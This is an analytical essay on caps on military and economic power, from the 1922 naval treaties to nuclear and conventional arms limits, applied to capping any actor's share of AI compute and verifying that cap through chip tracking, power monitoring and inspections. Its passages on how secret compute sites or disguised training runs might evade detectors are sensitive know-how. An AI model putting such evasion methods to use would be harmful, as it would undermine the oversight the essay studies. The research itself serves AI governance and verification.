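After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships faster than they could comfortably pay for them. They signed the Five-Power Treaty with France and Italy in Washington on 6 February 1922, agreeing to stop and to cap each country's tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers).

| Country | Limit (tons) | Share of the five limits |
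|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 30.6% |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 30.6% |
| Japan | 315,000 | 18.4% |
| France | 175,000 | 10.2% |
| Italy | 175,000 | 10.2% |

The first three figures form the 5:5:3 ratio. All five limits were absolute ceilings, but as long as every country built up to its limit, they worked like a share cap of just under 31%.

Most of the five powers that signed the Washington Naval Treaty were already over their limits and had to scrap ships, according to the U.S. Navy's history of the conference. Admiralty Trilogy's *Washington Naval Treaty of 1922* puts the total scrapped at over 1.6 million tons, including both old and new ships, which is nearly as much as the treaty let them keep. The delegates bargained over individual ships. In the compromise that Naval Gazing (2018) describes, Japan kept the battleship *Mutsu* in exchange for scrapping more old ships,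 the Americans finished two ships that were over 90% complete, and the British, who had none under construction, could build two new ones.

Japan's naval staff had wanted 70% of the American tonnage, not 60%. Under Lanchester's square law, a fleet with 60% of its rival's ships has 36% of the rival's strength, and one with 70% has 49%, so the ten-point difference mattered more than it seems to. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister, accepted the lower figure. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains that he saw a benefit in making the Americans shrink the fleet that threatened Japan. The United States and Britain also promised not to add fortifications in places such as the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong.

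Each country had to tell the others the displacement and building dates of its new capital ships. There were no inspections, so countries relied on naval attachés and spies to check these reports. That was good enough for battleships, which take years to build and are hard to hide.

The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit how many a country could have, and all five navies were soon building cruisers up to that size. A conference in Geneva in 1927 tried to limit the number and failed, mainly because the British and Americans could not agree.

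The treaty also limited aircraft carrier tonnage, but it let countries convert some of the big hulls they would otherwise have had to scrap. The United States made two carriers this way and Japan made two, *Akagi* and *Kaga*, which later took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor. The treaty had set its strictest limits on battleships, but by then carriers were replacing them as the most important warships.

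The London Naval Treaty of 1930 was meant to close the gaps. Its first article, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, stopped work on replacement capital ships from 1931 to 1936. The United States, Britain and Japan also accepted limits on their total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Japan got 60% of the American tonnage for cruisers with 8-inch guns, about 70% for lighter cruisers and destroyers, and the same tonnage for submarines. France and Italy did not accept these new tonnage limits.

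Designers then exploited the treaties' definitions. Japan's *Mogami*-class cruisers carried fifteen 6-inch guns, so they counted as light cruisers, but the navy replaced the guns with 8-inch ones once the treaties had lapsed. Japan had also announced the ships at 8,500 tons when they were much heavier. Italy's *Zara*-class cruisers were more than a tenth over the 10,000-ton limit. The British got good evidence of this only in 1936, when one of the Italian ships, *Gorizia*, put in to Gibraltar for repairs after an accident.

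On 29 December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice that the Washington Naval Treaty required, and the treaty's limits expired at the end of 1936. In 1937 Japan began building the battleship *Yamato* behind screens that hid the shipyard. The ship displaced more than 60,000 tons, while the treaty had allowed at most 35,000 tons per ship.

Historians disagree about whether the treaties did any good. Critics such as Robert Kaufman, in *Arms Control during the Pre-Nuclear Era* (1990), think the limits made the democracies complacent while Japan prepared for war. Emily Goldman, in *Sunken Treaties* (1994), judges the Washington agreement, which came with a political settlement in the Pacific, more favorably than the later conferences, which treated tonnage as a technical problem.

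The critics have a point about complacency, since the United States did not build up to its limits until the mid-1930s, though no treaty forced it to neglect its navy. The limits probably prevented a battleship race for about 14 years. But they did not address the reasons for the rivalry, and Japan's army seized Manchuria in 1931 while the limits were still in force.

Leaving the naval treaties turned out badly for Japan. The ratio that many of its admirals resented had also limited the United States, which had far more industry. In 1940, Congress voted to expand the US Navy by about 70%, which Japanese shipyards could not match.

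### Missiles and warheads

The first limits on long-range nuclear missiles had a similar gap, since they capped launchers but not warheads. The United States and the Soviet Union signed them in May 1972, after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), and they were to last five years. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, the Americans could keep 1,054 missile silos and up to 710 launch tubes on submarines, and the Soviets 1,618 silos and up to 950 tubes. Negotiators counted launchers because satellites could see them but could not see how many warheads were on each missile.

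SALT I limited launchers but not the number of warheads each missile could carry. Engineers had just worked out how to put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target, a technology known as MIRV. The United States had not added any launchers since 1967 but was fitting MIRVs to the missiles it had, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *SALT 1*. By the late 1970s it had 550 Minuteman III missiles with three warheads each and 496 Poseidon missiles with about ten each. Together they carried roughly 6,600 warheads, but SALT I counted them the same as 1,046 single-warhead missiles.

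This was partly due to unlucky timing. The talks were due to start in autumn 1968 but began a year late, and *SALT Treaties* points out that the United States successfully tested MIRVs in the meantime, five years ahead of the Soviets. The Americans had little wish to bargain away a new advantage. But Soviet missiles were bigger and could carry more weight, so once the Soviets had MIRVs too, American planners began to worry about their own silos. *Diverting the Arms Race*, a study of the negotiations, calls the decision to leave MIRVs out a mistake.

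Later treaties limited the number of warheads. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* gives the limit for each side as 6,000 under START (signed in 1991), 2,200 under a 2002 treaty, and 1,550 under New START (in effect from 2011). New START also limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and to 800 launchers including those not in use. The limit on spare launchers was meant to prevent breakout, in which a side moves quickly from compliance to far above the cap.

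Counting warheads required inspectors. START allowed 28 short-notice inspections a year, while New START allowed fewer but more thorough ones, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*. Inspectors could visit a missile base, choose a missile and count its warheads. *New START Treaty Implementation Update* records that each side used all 18 of its inspections in 2011 and that the two sides had exchanged over 2,300 notifications about their forces by 2012.

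These treaties have the best record of any in this history. NTI's *The End of New START* credits them with helping to cut the world's stockpile from 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. But New START counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry, and left out short-range weapons, of which Russia has more than the United States. It also left out China, which has nearly tripled its stockpile since 2020, to more than 600 warheads.

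The inspections ended well before the treaty did. Both sides paused them during the Covid pandemic, Russia refused to restart them in 2022, and in February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation because of American support for Ukraine. He promised to keep to the treaty's numerical limits. American intelligence saw no large violation, but without inspections the State Department could not confirm that Russia was complying. In one report, the department said Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for parts of 2024, as the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* recounts.

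New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep observing its limits for another year. President Trump said that sounded like a good idea but never formally answered, and hours after the treaty expired he called it "badly negotiated" and asked for a better one, DW reported. Russia's foreign minister then told parliament that Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026). China refused to join talks, saying the two larger powers should cut first.

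Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and agreed to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) found no steps towards limits in their statement, although Xi left out China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will negotiate. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that the dialogue has no timetable and that Putin said the statement set no ambitious goals. As of December there were no negotiations on limits in any format, according to Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

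If both countries loaded every missile and bomber to capacity, their deployed arsenals could nearly double. The Federation of American Scientists thinks that very unlikely, but its estimates for the United States give an idea of how quickly a capped state can break out:

| Forces | Warheads it could add | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers | up to 800 | days or weeks for those stored at the bases |
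| Submarines | 400–500 realistically, 800–900 at most | many months |
| Land-based missiles | up to 400 | years for part of it |

Making arms treaties permanent has not prevented withdrawal either. SALT I also produced a treaty of unlimited duration limiting missile defences, which the United States left in 2002. It left another, on intermediate-range missiles, in 2019, both times because the government of the day decided that the treaty no longer served national security (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

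### The one-third rule in Europe

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), signed in November 1990, gave NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact equal allowances of weapons between the Atlantic and the Urals, including 20,000 tanks each. Article VI also limited any one state to about a third of the two alliances' combined total. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article VI*, this "sufficiency rule" was meant to stop a single state from building up an overwhelming advantage in the weapons most useful for a large surprise attack.

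| Weapon | Limit for all states | Limit for one state | Share | Soviet entitlement | Next largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 40,000 | 13,300 | 33.3% | 13,150 | Germany, 4,166 |
| Armoured vehicles | 60,000 | 20,000 | 33.3% | 20,000 | United States, 5,372 |
| Artillery | 40,000 | 13,700 | 34.3% | 13,175 | Turkey, 3,523 |
| Combat aircraft | 13,600 | 5,150 | 37.9% | 5,150 | Britain and Germany, 900 each |
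| Attack helicopters | 4,000 | 1,500 | 37.5% | 1,500 | United States, 518 |

The rule applied to all 22 states but in practice limited only the Soviet Union, and the "third" was 38% for aircraft. American forces looked small because the treaty did not count anything on American soil.

The drafters turned the share into fixed numbers, so no country had to scrap tanks just because others had cut their forces. The treaty also made each state answerable for its own total, so that a bloc could not hide a violator. Once a bloc had reached its limit, a member could raise its entitlement only if an ally gave up the same amount. Allies could not use each other's unused entitlements, so if the United States was entitled to 1,000 tanks and kept 500, Germany could not claim the other 500.

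Parties exchanged data and received inspectors. They had 40 months to get down to their limits, with a quarter of the cuts due in the first 16. The treaty also specified how they could dispose of each weapon. They could destroy a tank, convert it to civilian work, put it on display or use it for target practice. According to NTI, each bloc could keep 16,500 of its 20,000 permitted tanks in active units and had to put the rest in designated storage.

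The Soviets found ways around the treaty before they signed it. They moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Urals, where the limits did not apply, and then claimed that three army divisions were naval coastal defence troops. After months of argument, they agreed to count the divisions' equipment and to destroy some of the weapons they had moved. The treaty itself also let each country keep up to 1,000 infantry fighting vehicles in its internal security forces without counting them, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article III*.

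The treaty still destroyed about 50,000 pieces of equipment by 1995, according to RFE/RL. Most of the burden fell on the Soviet side, and *CFE Treaty* argues that Moscow would never have accepted this if the Cold War had not been almost over. The Soviet Union was a leader in decline and signed in the same year that it lost its allies, so the treaty is not evidence that a confident leader will agree to a one-third cap.

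The rule was also never really tested, because no state was close to the cap on any one state by the time it applied. The limits took full effect in November 1995, four years after the Soviet Union broke up. Its successors had divided the Soviet entitlement among themselves, and Russia's part was 6,400 tanks, or 16% of the total for all states.

The limits on blocs fared worse, because countries changed sides. By 2004, all of the Soviet Union's former Warsaw Pact allies had joined NATO. Under the original entitlements, NATO's expanded membership was entitled to about 26,000 tanks and the former Soviet republics to 13,150, although the treaty was meant to keep the two blocs equal. The three Baltic states, which joined NATO in 2004, had never signed the treaty, so it did not limit the forces that other members could station there.

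Negotiators had foreseen the problem, and a 1999 revision of the treaty replaced the bloc limits with national ones. NATO members would not ratify it until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova. Russia suspended the original treaty in December 2007 and formally left in November 2023, and NATO members then suspended it too. A cap on named blocs can hardly last longer than the blocs themselves. A cap on individual states alone would have survived the realignment better, but it would have allowed one alliance to hold two-thirds of the tanks.

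### Banks and satellites

In the United States, the Riegle-Neal Act of 1994 stops a bank from buying banks in other states if it would end up with more than 10% of the country's insured-bank deposits. The cap left out savings institutions, which take deposits much as banks do, until the Dodd-Frank Act closed that gap in 2010. Dodd-Frank also added a 10% limit on a company's share of the financial industry's liabilities.

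Like the liabilities limit, the deposit limit restricts only takeovers, and both make an exception for rescuing failing banks. JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, already had more than 10% of deposits in May 2023, when regulators let it buy First Republic, which had just collapsed. The exception is understandable, since a rescuer has to be strong, but it makes the cap weakest in a crisis. A similar exception in a power cap would let the strongest state absorb the others when they were failing.

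Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, limited votes instead of assets. Members voted roughly in proportion to their use of the system. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began in 1964 with 60.1% of the votes and a guarantee that its share would never fall below 50.5%. But 14 kinds of important decision also needed 12.5% of the votes from other members. For some of these, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days of deadlock. Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5% between them, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them forever.

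The founders had agreed to negotiate permanent terms later. Those terms took effect in 1973 and capped the American vote at 40%, however much of the system the United States used. Unlike Hempstead's excess votes in Nassau County, which disappeared, American votes above the cap went in equal parts to the other members, so the American share of the total was no more than 40%.

This is a rare case of a leading state giving up a majority. The United States did so partly because it wanted a quick deal in 1964 and expected its technical lead to shrink anyway. It also had other options. The American military had its own satellites, and over the following decades domestic systems, regional systems and fibre-optic cables took much of Intelsat's business. Control of the organisation became less valuable as a result, and its members privatised it in 2001.

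### The cases compared

| Case | Cap | Check | Way round it | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval treaties, 1922 and 1930 | Tonnage, at 5:5:3 for the three largest navies | Declarations, attachés, spies | Cruisers, carriers, false tonnages | Japan gave notice in 1934 |
| SALT I, 1972 | Missile launchers | Satellites | Several warheads per missile | Later treaties replaced it |
| New START, 2011 | 1,550 deployed warheads each | Satellites, data, 18 inspections a year | Bombers, short-range weapons, spare capacity | Expired in February 2026 |
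| CFE, 1990 | Half for each bloc, about a third for one state | Data and inspections | Weapons moved east of the Urals | Russia suspended it in 2007 and left in 2023 |
| US bank laws, 1994 and 2010 | 10% of deposits or liabilities | Regulators review each merger | Growth without takeovers, rescues | Still in force |
| Intelsat, 1973 | 40% of votes | The organisation counts the votes | Separate satellites and cables | Privatised in 2001 |

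The caps still in force are those a government imposes on actors subject to its laws. A bank needs a regulator's permission to merge, and if refused, it can sue but can't withdraw from American law. Congress didn't need the largest banks' consent to set the limit. The arms treaties needed every party's signature, and any party could leave after giving notice: two years under the Washington treaty, 150 days under CFE and three months under New START. The others could then do little except rearm. Plans after 1945 to put atomic energy under an international authority would have changed this, but they were never carried out.

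So a cap on companies is much more likely to succeed than a cap on states, at least while the state remains stronger than the companies. The bank laws would be a weak precedent for capping a company whose AI could outfight or outwit its regulators.

### What is different about software

Under every arms treaty discussed here, rivals shifted money from capped to uncapped weapons, and negotiators eventually limited those weapons too. They took 8 years to limit cruisers and 19 years to move from limiting launchers in SALT I to limiting warheads in START. Those delays were tolerable because ships and missiles improve slowly. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, the rate Ho and colleagues estimate, 8 years of unregulated progress would multiply what each chip can do by more than a million.

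Notice periods have the same weakness. Two years' notice was a useful warning in 1934 because a battleship took at least that long to build, so rivals had time to start their own. At the sixfold annual rate, a state that gave two years' notice could be getting 36 times as much out of the same chips by the time the limits ended.

MIRVs are the nearest parallel to better algorithms, because they multiplied the power of each launcher without adding launchers. But the United States had to flight-test them where the Soviets could watch, then refit its missiles one at a time over several years. A developer can test a new algorithm indoors and install it in every data centre it owns within days.

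Disarmament is also a poor model for limiting AI. An inspector who watches someone scrap a battleship or a tank knows it is gone, but a company that deletes an AI model in front of an inspector may still have a copy. Models are also easier to move out of a treaty's area. The Soviets needed thousands of railway wagons to get their weapons past the Urals, but a copy of a model could be sent over a cable.

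AI hardware is more like the old cases. Large data centres and chip factories take years to build and need a lot of electricity, so outsiders can count them much as naval attachés once counted warships. A cap on chips could therefore borrow much from these treaties, including individual entitlements, phased reductions and limits on spare capacity. It would also start with a gap like the one in SALT I, which limited missile launchers but not warheads, because it would not cover the software that runs on the chips.

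## Could a secret breach be detected?

To exceed a compute cap in secret, an actor would have to keep some of its chips out of the count. How hard that is depends mostly on how many it has to hide. Suppose the world has 20 million AI chips, no actor may hold more than 30%, and one state openly holds 25%. That state would have to hide another million chips just to reach the limit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, so a million would need about 1.3 gigawatts, more than most nuclear reactors produce. Other countries would have a good chance of noticing. If the cap were 0.01%, or 2,000 chips, an actor already at the cap could hide another 2,000 in one ordinary-looking building.

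Inspectors could look for cheating at every stage from the chip factory to the finished computation. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates how ready the technology is. "High" means that no technological hurdle remains, "medium" that the technology needs significant work before real-world use, and "low" that no working prototype exists.

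| Stage | Check | Who could do it | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | Watch for new chip factories | Any state with satellites | High |
| Factory | Inspect production | Resident inspectors | Medium |
| Shipment | Track chips from maker to buyer | Manufacturers and distributors | High |
| Data centre | Visit and count the chips | Inspectors | High |
| Data centre | Have chips report their own location | Devices built into the chips | Low |
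| Workload | Monitor the whole data centre | Inspectors with their own meters | High |
| Workload | Monitor each chip | Devices on or beside the chips | Low |
| Any | Recruit spies and protect whistleblowers | Governments | High |

If one check misses a secret breach, another may still catch it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle catch large breaches by itself: security features inside AI chips, taps on the data passing between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. If each layer missed half of all breaches, independently of the others, only 1 breach in 64 would escape all six. But a government that controlled the utilities, the guards and the staff could make several layers fail at once.

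Baker and colleagues think the three layers that rely on people could start with little preparation. They expect that violators could get around the three technical layers until researchers solve a long list of problems. Barnett and colleagues are less pessimistic about outside sensors.

### From the factory to the owner

New chips are the easiest to count. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) identify several bottlenecks in making advanced chips, including the chipmaker TSMC, the three firms that make high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch company ASML, which alone makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at these firms' plants could follow each chip through testing and packaging to a registered data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to work today, because nobody could build a secret factory for leading chips and governments could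 halt production if tracking failed.

Chips already sold are harder to trace. Epoch AI has matched 15.7 million of 20.2 million to the companies that own them. Another 1.1 million are in China, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, leaving about a million unaccounted for, or 5% of the total. The state in the opening example would have to hide that many, so it would need to have collected nearly all of the unaccounted-for chips.

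Aarne and Petrie propose a census based on chip makers' sales records. An international body would then keep a register of chips, data centres, factories and chip-making machines, and pay random visits to check it. Inspectors would not have to see everything. If they examine a random fraction *p* of all chips, each chip escapes with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* bad chips all escape with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The chance of catching at least one is therefore:

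1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

Aarne and Petrie give this formula in a footnote that labels it as the chance of catching none, though they use it correctly.

| Bad chips | Chance of catching one, examining 1 in 1,000 | Chance of catching one, examining 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The test must also be accurate. If it recognises only half of the bad chips it examines, the 63% in the first column falls to 39%. Sampling is nearly useless against a single bad chip, and Aarne and Petrie warn that one may be enough to steal a powerful model.

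Breaching a high share cap would involve so many chips that inspectors could detect it by checking a tiny sample. They could pick serial numbers at random from factory records and ask the owners to produce those chips. If a million of the world's 20 million chips had gone to secret sites, a sample of 60 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Inspectors would need a larger sample in practice, because owners also lose and scrap chips. If 1% were missing for innocent reasons, about 10 chips in a sample of 1,000 would be missing if nobody had cheated, and about 60 if someone had hidden a million.

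### Looking for hidden data centres

If records are missing, outsiders have to look for the buildings that house the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten compare what outsiders could see at sites of different sizes. The shares below assume a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Share of world total | What gives the site away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 10 MW | 0.05% | Cooling towers that are unusual for a building of that size |
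| 1,000 | about 1 MW | 0.005% | Little; hospitals and hotels have similar chillers |
| 100 | about 0.1 MW | 0.0005% | Nothing distinctive; everything fits in a 12-metre container |

In one test on satellite images, a program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. The owners of those sites were not trying to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that if owners did try, nobody could rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though sites at the upper end would be difficult to hide.

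A state hiding a million chips would need at least 10 such sites. If each site had an independent 10% chance of discovery, other countries would have a 65% chance of finding at least one of 10 sites, and an almost 100% chance if there were 100. But smaller sites would each be harder to find, so spreading the chips across more sites would raise the chance of detection by less than these figures suggest.

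Electricity records can narrow the search. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, considers someone in the United States who splits a forbidden training run among sites with 16 H100s each. One site draws about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 homes. It would stand out on its own meter, because most businesses use far less power at night. It would be much harder to notice inside a larger business, and Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American sites are large enough to hide one.

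A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would need about 130 of these sites for two years. Inspectors who visited roughly 2,650 of the candidates a year, chosen at random, would have a 95% chance of finding at least one within those two years. Even in Parshall's worst case, they would need about 6,700 visits a year, and American workplace-safety inspectors already make about 30,000. A run a tenth of the size would be much harder to catch, because it would need only 13 sites, and finding one would take about 24,000 visits a year.

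Utilities have found loads of this size before. In British Columbia, about 4,000 cannabis farms were running on stolen electricity, each drawing about as much power as one of Parshall's sites. The utility reduced the theft by over 80% by comparing readings at different points in the grid.

Parshall's main estimates assume that inspectors always detect a breach when they visit the site where it is happening, and that they can trust the utilities' data. The second assumption is reasonable when a government is policing its own companies, but much less so when it is checking a rival government that controls its own utilities.

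Nobody seems to have estimated how long a secret AI project could typically go unnoticed. Parshall's figures imply that in one case, with 2,650 visits a year and 130 sites all running from the start, discovery becomes more likely than not after about five and a half months. Governments have kept weapons programmes secret for much longer. Israel bombed an undeclared Syrian reactor in 2007, about six years after construction began. A treaty banning germ weapons took effect in 1975 without any provision for inspections, and the Soviet Union hid the scale of its programme for the next 14 years, until a senior scientist defected.

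Large projects need many people, any of whom could report a breach. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a breach, the chance that at least one would report it is 94%. With 10 people, the chance is under 10%. Replacing researchers with AI would weaken this check, just as replacing human soldiers with AI would weaken the check that those soldiers provide. Some people would still have to build and maintain the data centres.

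How much confidence is enough depends on what a cheat stands to gain. Parshall uses a standard result from inspection theory, in which a rational actor cheats only if:

chance of being caught < gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

If an actor would gain 19 times as much from cheating successfully as it would lose from being punished, cheating is worth the risk unless the chance of being caught is at least 95%. An actor that expected a decisive strategic advantage might put the gain far higher, and might expect to be too strong to punish by the time anyone found out.

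### What the chips are doing, and for whom

To enforce a cap on compute use, inspectors would need to know who is running each chip. Cloud companies record how much capacity they rent to each customer, and governments could audit those records. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes such audits as novel and relatively invasive. Auditors could see how much one customer used, but could easily miss that ten customers were fronts for the same actor.

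A power meter can help reveal whether chips are training an AI model. During training, chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so their power use rises and falls in a rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, built a detector that follows this rhythm even when it drifts. In simulations, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs within five minutes, with a 1% false-alarm rate, using a meter outside the operator's control that took at least two readings a second.

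They then tried eight ways of hiding training. Only one got past the detector. At its strongest, it hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but over a whole day the detector still caught at least 87% of those runs. In small-scale tests, hiding also required 93% to 267% more compute to get equally good results. The false-alarm rate over a day was 0.1%, so inspectors watching 1,000 honest data centres would get about one false alarm a day.

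These results come from a model of a data centre rather than measurements of a real one. The method also suits a limit on training better than a cap on AI-enabled power, which must also cover the running of finished models. Other techniques could record more of what a data centre does. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a data centre and the outside world so that inspectors can check it against the operator's declarations. It does not address undeclared sites.

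A FlexHEG, the tamper-resistant device that Aarne and Petrie propose for AI chips, would see more than an outside meter could. It would work roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer seals the AI chip in a secure enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor.
2. The guarantee processor monitors the AI chip's work and compares it with agreed rules.
3. It produces a short statement, for example that the AI chip ran only approved models in May, and signs it with a secret cryptographic key. Outsiders can check the signature without seeing the models or the data.
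4. If the parties have agreed to automatic enforcement, it also blocks forbidden work.
5. If anyone breaks into the enclosure, the device disables itself.

To help enforce a cap, the device could also confirm roughly where the chip is and record when it was switched off, which might be a sign of tampering. Inspectors would still have to check a random sample of devices in person, since no enclosure is completely tamper-proof.

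States would have to trust the device before relying on it, and each might suspect a rival of hiding a flaw in the design. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting two guarantee processors in every device, one from each rival bloc, and locking the device if their outputs differ. They imagine this might raise the cost of security from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost. The arrangement would also protect other countries, unless the two blocs colluded.

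Existing security hardware has a discouraging record. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in related security features from Intel and AMD. They calculate that replacing 4 million H100s because of such a flaw would cost $120 billion, which is one reason to put the security features in a separate device. Research on FlexHEGs received $4.1 million in grants in 2024.

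Until such devices work, inspectors would have to rely mainly on visits. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes physical inspection as the most straightforward method and one that is usable now, but notes that it is labour-intensive and cannot be continuous. Tamper-resistant cameras could cover some of the time between visits.

### Inspections that reveal too much

States may refuse a detection method even if it works. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it endangers that state's security. An agreement is possible only if some level of inspection meets both conditions, and often none does. One of their cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, where inspectors who could search for banned weapons could also learn things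 that would help an enemy attack the country.

A register of data centres could also serve as a list of targets. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. That comparison is only partly reassuring, because each country also had submarines that the other could not easily find. A state with all its compute in a few large, registered buildings would have no hidden reserve.

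How much inspections reveal depends on what the cap measures. Baker and colleagues regard records of chip ownership as less sensitive than records of chip use, which would contain a company's models and algorithms. Checking a cap on the number of chips would therefore expose fewer secrets than checking a cap on capability.

The "trusted cluster" that Baker and colleagues describe could ease the trade-off. It is a small group of computers that the inspectors supply and secure. The inspected party puts its models and data in and controls everything that comes out, which might be only a pass or a fail. This assures the inspectors that the test was genuine and the inspected party that nobody copied its models.

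Breaches involving weapons would be harder to detect. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that states could verify rules on AI in data centres, but that detailed rules on AI in mobile devices, especially weapons, face severe political obstacles. An inspector might be able to count drones easily, but checking the software that makes one drone as effective as three others could also reveal how to defeat that drone.

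### What inspectors cannot see

Nobody can count algorithms as they count chips, because a valuable discovery may fit in a short file or in one engineer's memory. *The Closing Window* suggests regular interviews with leading researchers. It also notes that there are so few of them that a government might struggle to recruit many for a secret programme unnoticed. Neither interviewing researchers nor watching for recruitment would help much once AI systems did the research.

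Intentions are just as hard to verify. A country that builds large power stations and empty warehouses may be planning ordinary growth or preparing to exceed the cap, and the buildings would look the same in either case. Inspectors can at most limit how quickly the country could exceed the cap, for example by restricting its stock of spare chips.

Secret breaches of limits on decision authority would also be hard to detect, because inspectors could read an army's rules of command and watch its exercises without learning of a hidden loyalty in its machines. A cap on each actor's share of compute is therefore the only kind of power cap that looks verifiable soon, and only if the cap is high enough that a serious breach would require large sites.

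### Checking a cap for decades

*The Closing Window* (Peter Barnett, August 2026) lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. It rates 4 as reversible, 6 as difficult to reverse and 5 as almost impossible to reverse. Letting untracked chips spread is rated difficult to reverse. Continued progress in algorithms and the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model are both rated almost impossible to reverse.

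Creating such a model is hard to undo because training is much easier to police than use. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a few are enough to run it. The largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap disk. Training also leaves copies on so many machines that a developer could not prove it had deleted them all. Barnett concludes that governments should start tracking chips now, because nobody knows how to recognise the point of no return before passing it.

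*The Closing Window* cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A ban on a dangerous model fails once a small hidden site can train it. For this reason, Baker and colleagues doubt that any fixed limit on compute or capability can hold indefinitely, and Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that an expert panel keep revising the threshold. This argument concerns bans on dangerous systems, and some of it applies less to a share cap.

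A share cap is less fragile, because a hidden site with 10,000 chips still has 0.05% of the world's 20 million, however much each chip can do. Better algorithms would undermine the cap only if the site's owner kept them secret, or if AI became so powerful that even 0.05% of the world's chips could do enormous damage.

Old chips also matter less while the industry grows. A million untracked chips are 5% of a stock of 20 million, but only about 0.2% after the stock has tripled three times. A breach would become easier to hide once growth slowed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* reports that computing power per watt rises about 1.6-fold a year. If that continued for ten years while the world's total computing power stayed the same, the electricity needed to run a hidden 5% would fall from 1.3 gigawatts, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor, to about 12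 megawatts, which is near the lower limit of what satellites can recognise.

Making chips easier to track could also work against the purpose of a cap. *The Closing Window* recommends keeping chip-making in few countries and limiting direct sales to small buyers, who would rent computing from large data centres instead. Inspectors would have fewer places to check, but a few owners and host governments would control more of the compute. One compromise would be to let thousands of owners keep their chips in a few dozen monitored buildings. Inspection would stay manageable, but whichever government controlled the land could seize everyone's chips at once.

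## Who would enforce a cap without becoming the dominant power?

When inspectors find a breach, someone still has to make the violator give up the excess. Suppose a 30% cap covers everyone and one state reaches 40%. A police force able to defeat that state by itself would need more than 40%, so it would breach the cap by more than the state did. If the cap exempted the police force, members would need a way to control it, and any force strong enough to do that would raise the same problem.

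Within a country, courts, elections and the threat of disobedience restrain the police, but nothing comparable restrains great powers. According to Ross's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Dean Acheson, then a senior American diplomat, told him in November 1946, when governments were debating controls on atomic energy, that no marshal or sheriff could automatically enforce a treaty against a great power. If the Soviet Union broke one, Acheson expected the world to split almost at once into two blocs of roughly equal strength, as it was already split without a treaty.

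Most proposals therefore rely on ways for an enforcer to stop a violator without being more powerful than the violator. Disabling a data centre is usually easier than building one, and a country that relies on foreign chips might be stopped without force by cutting off its supply.

### Freeing everyone else from the limit

The simplest penalty is for the other parties to stop observing the limit if one party breaks it, which requires no enforcer. Aarne and Petrie describe agreements of this kind, in which chips can prove how they have been used but don't block any use. A state caught cheating would soon face rivals exceeding the limit too, because their own chips wouldn't prevent it.

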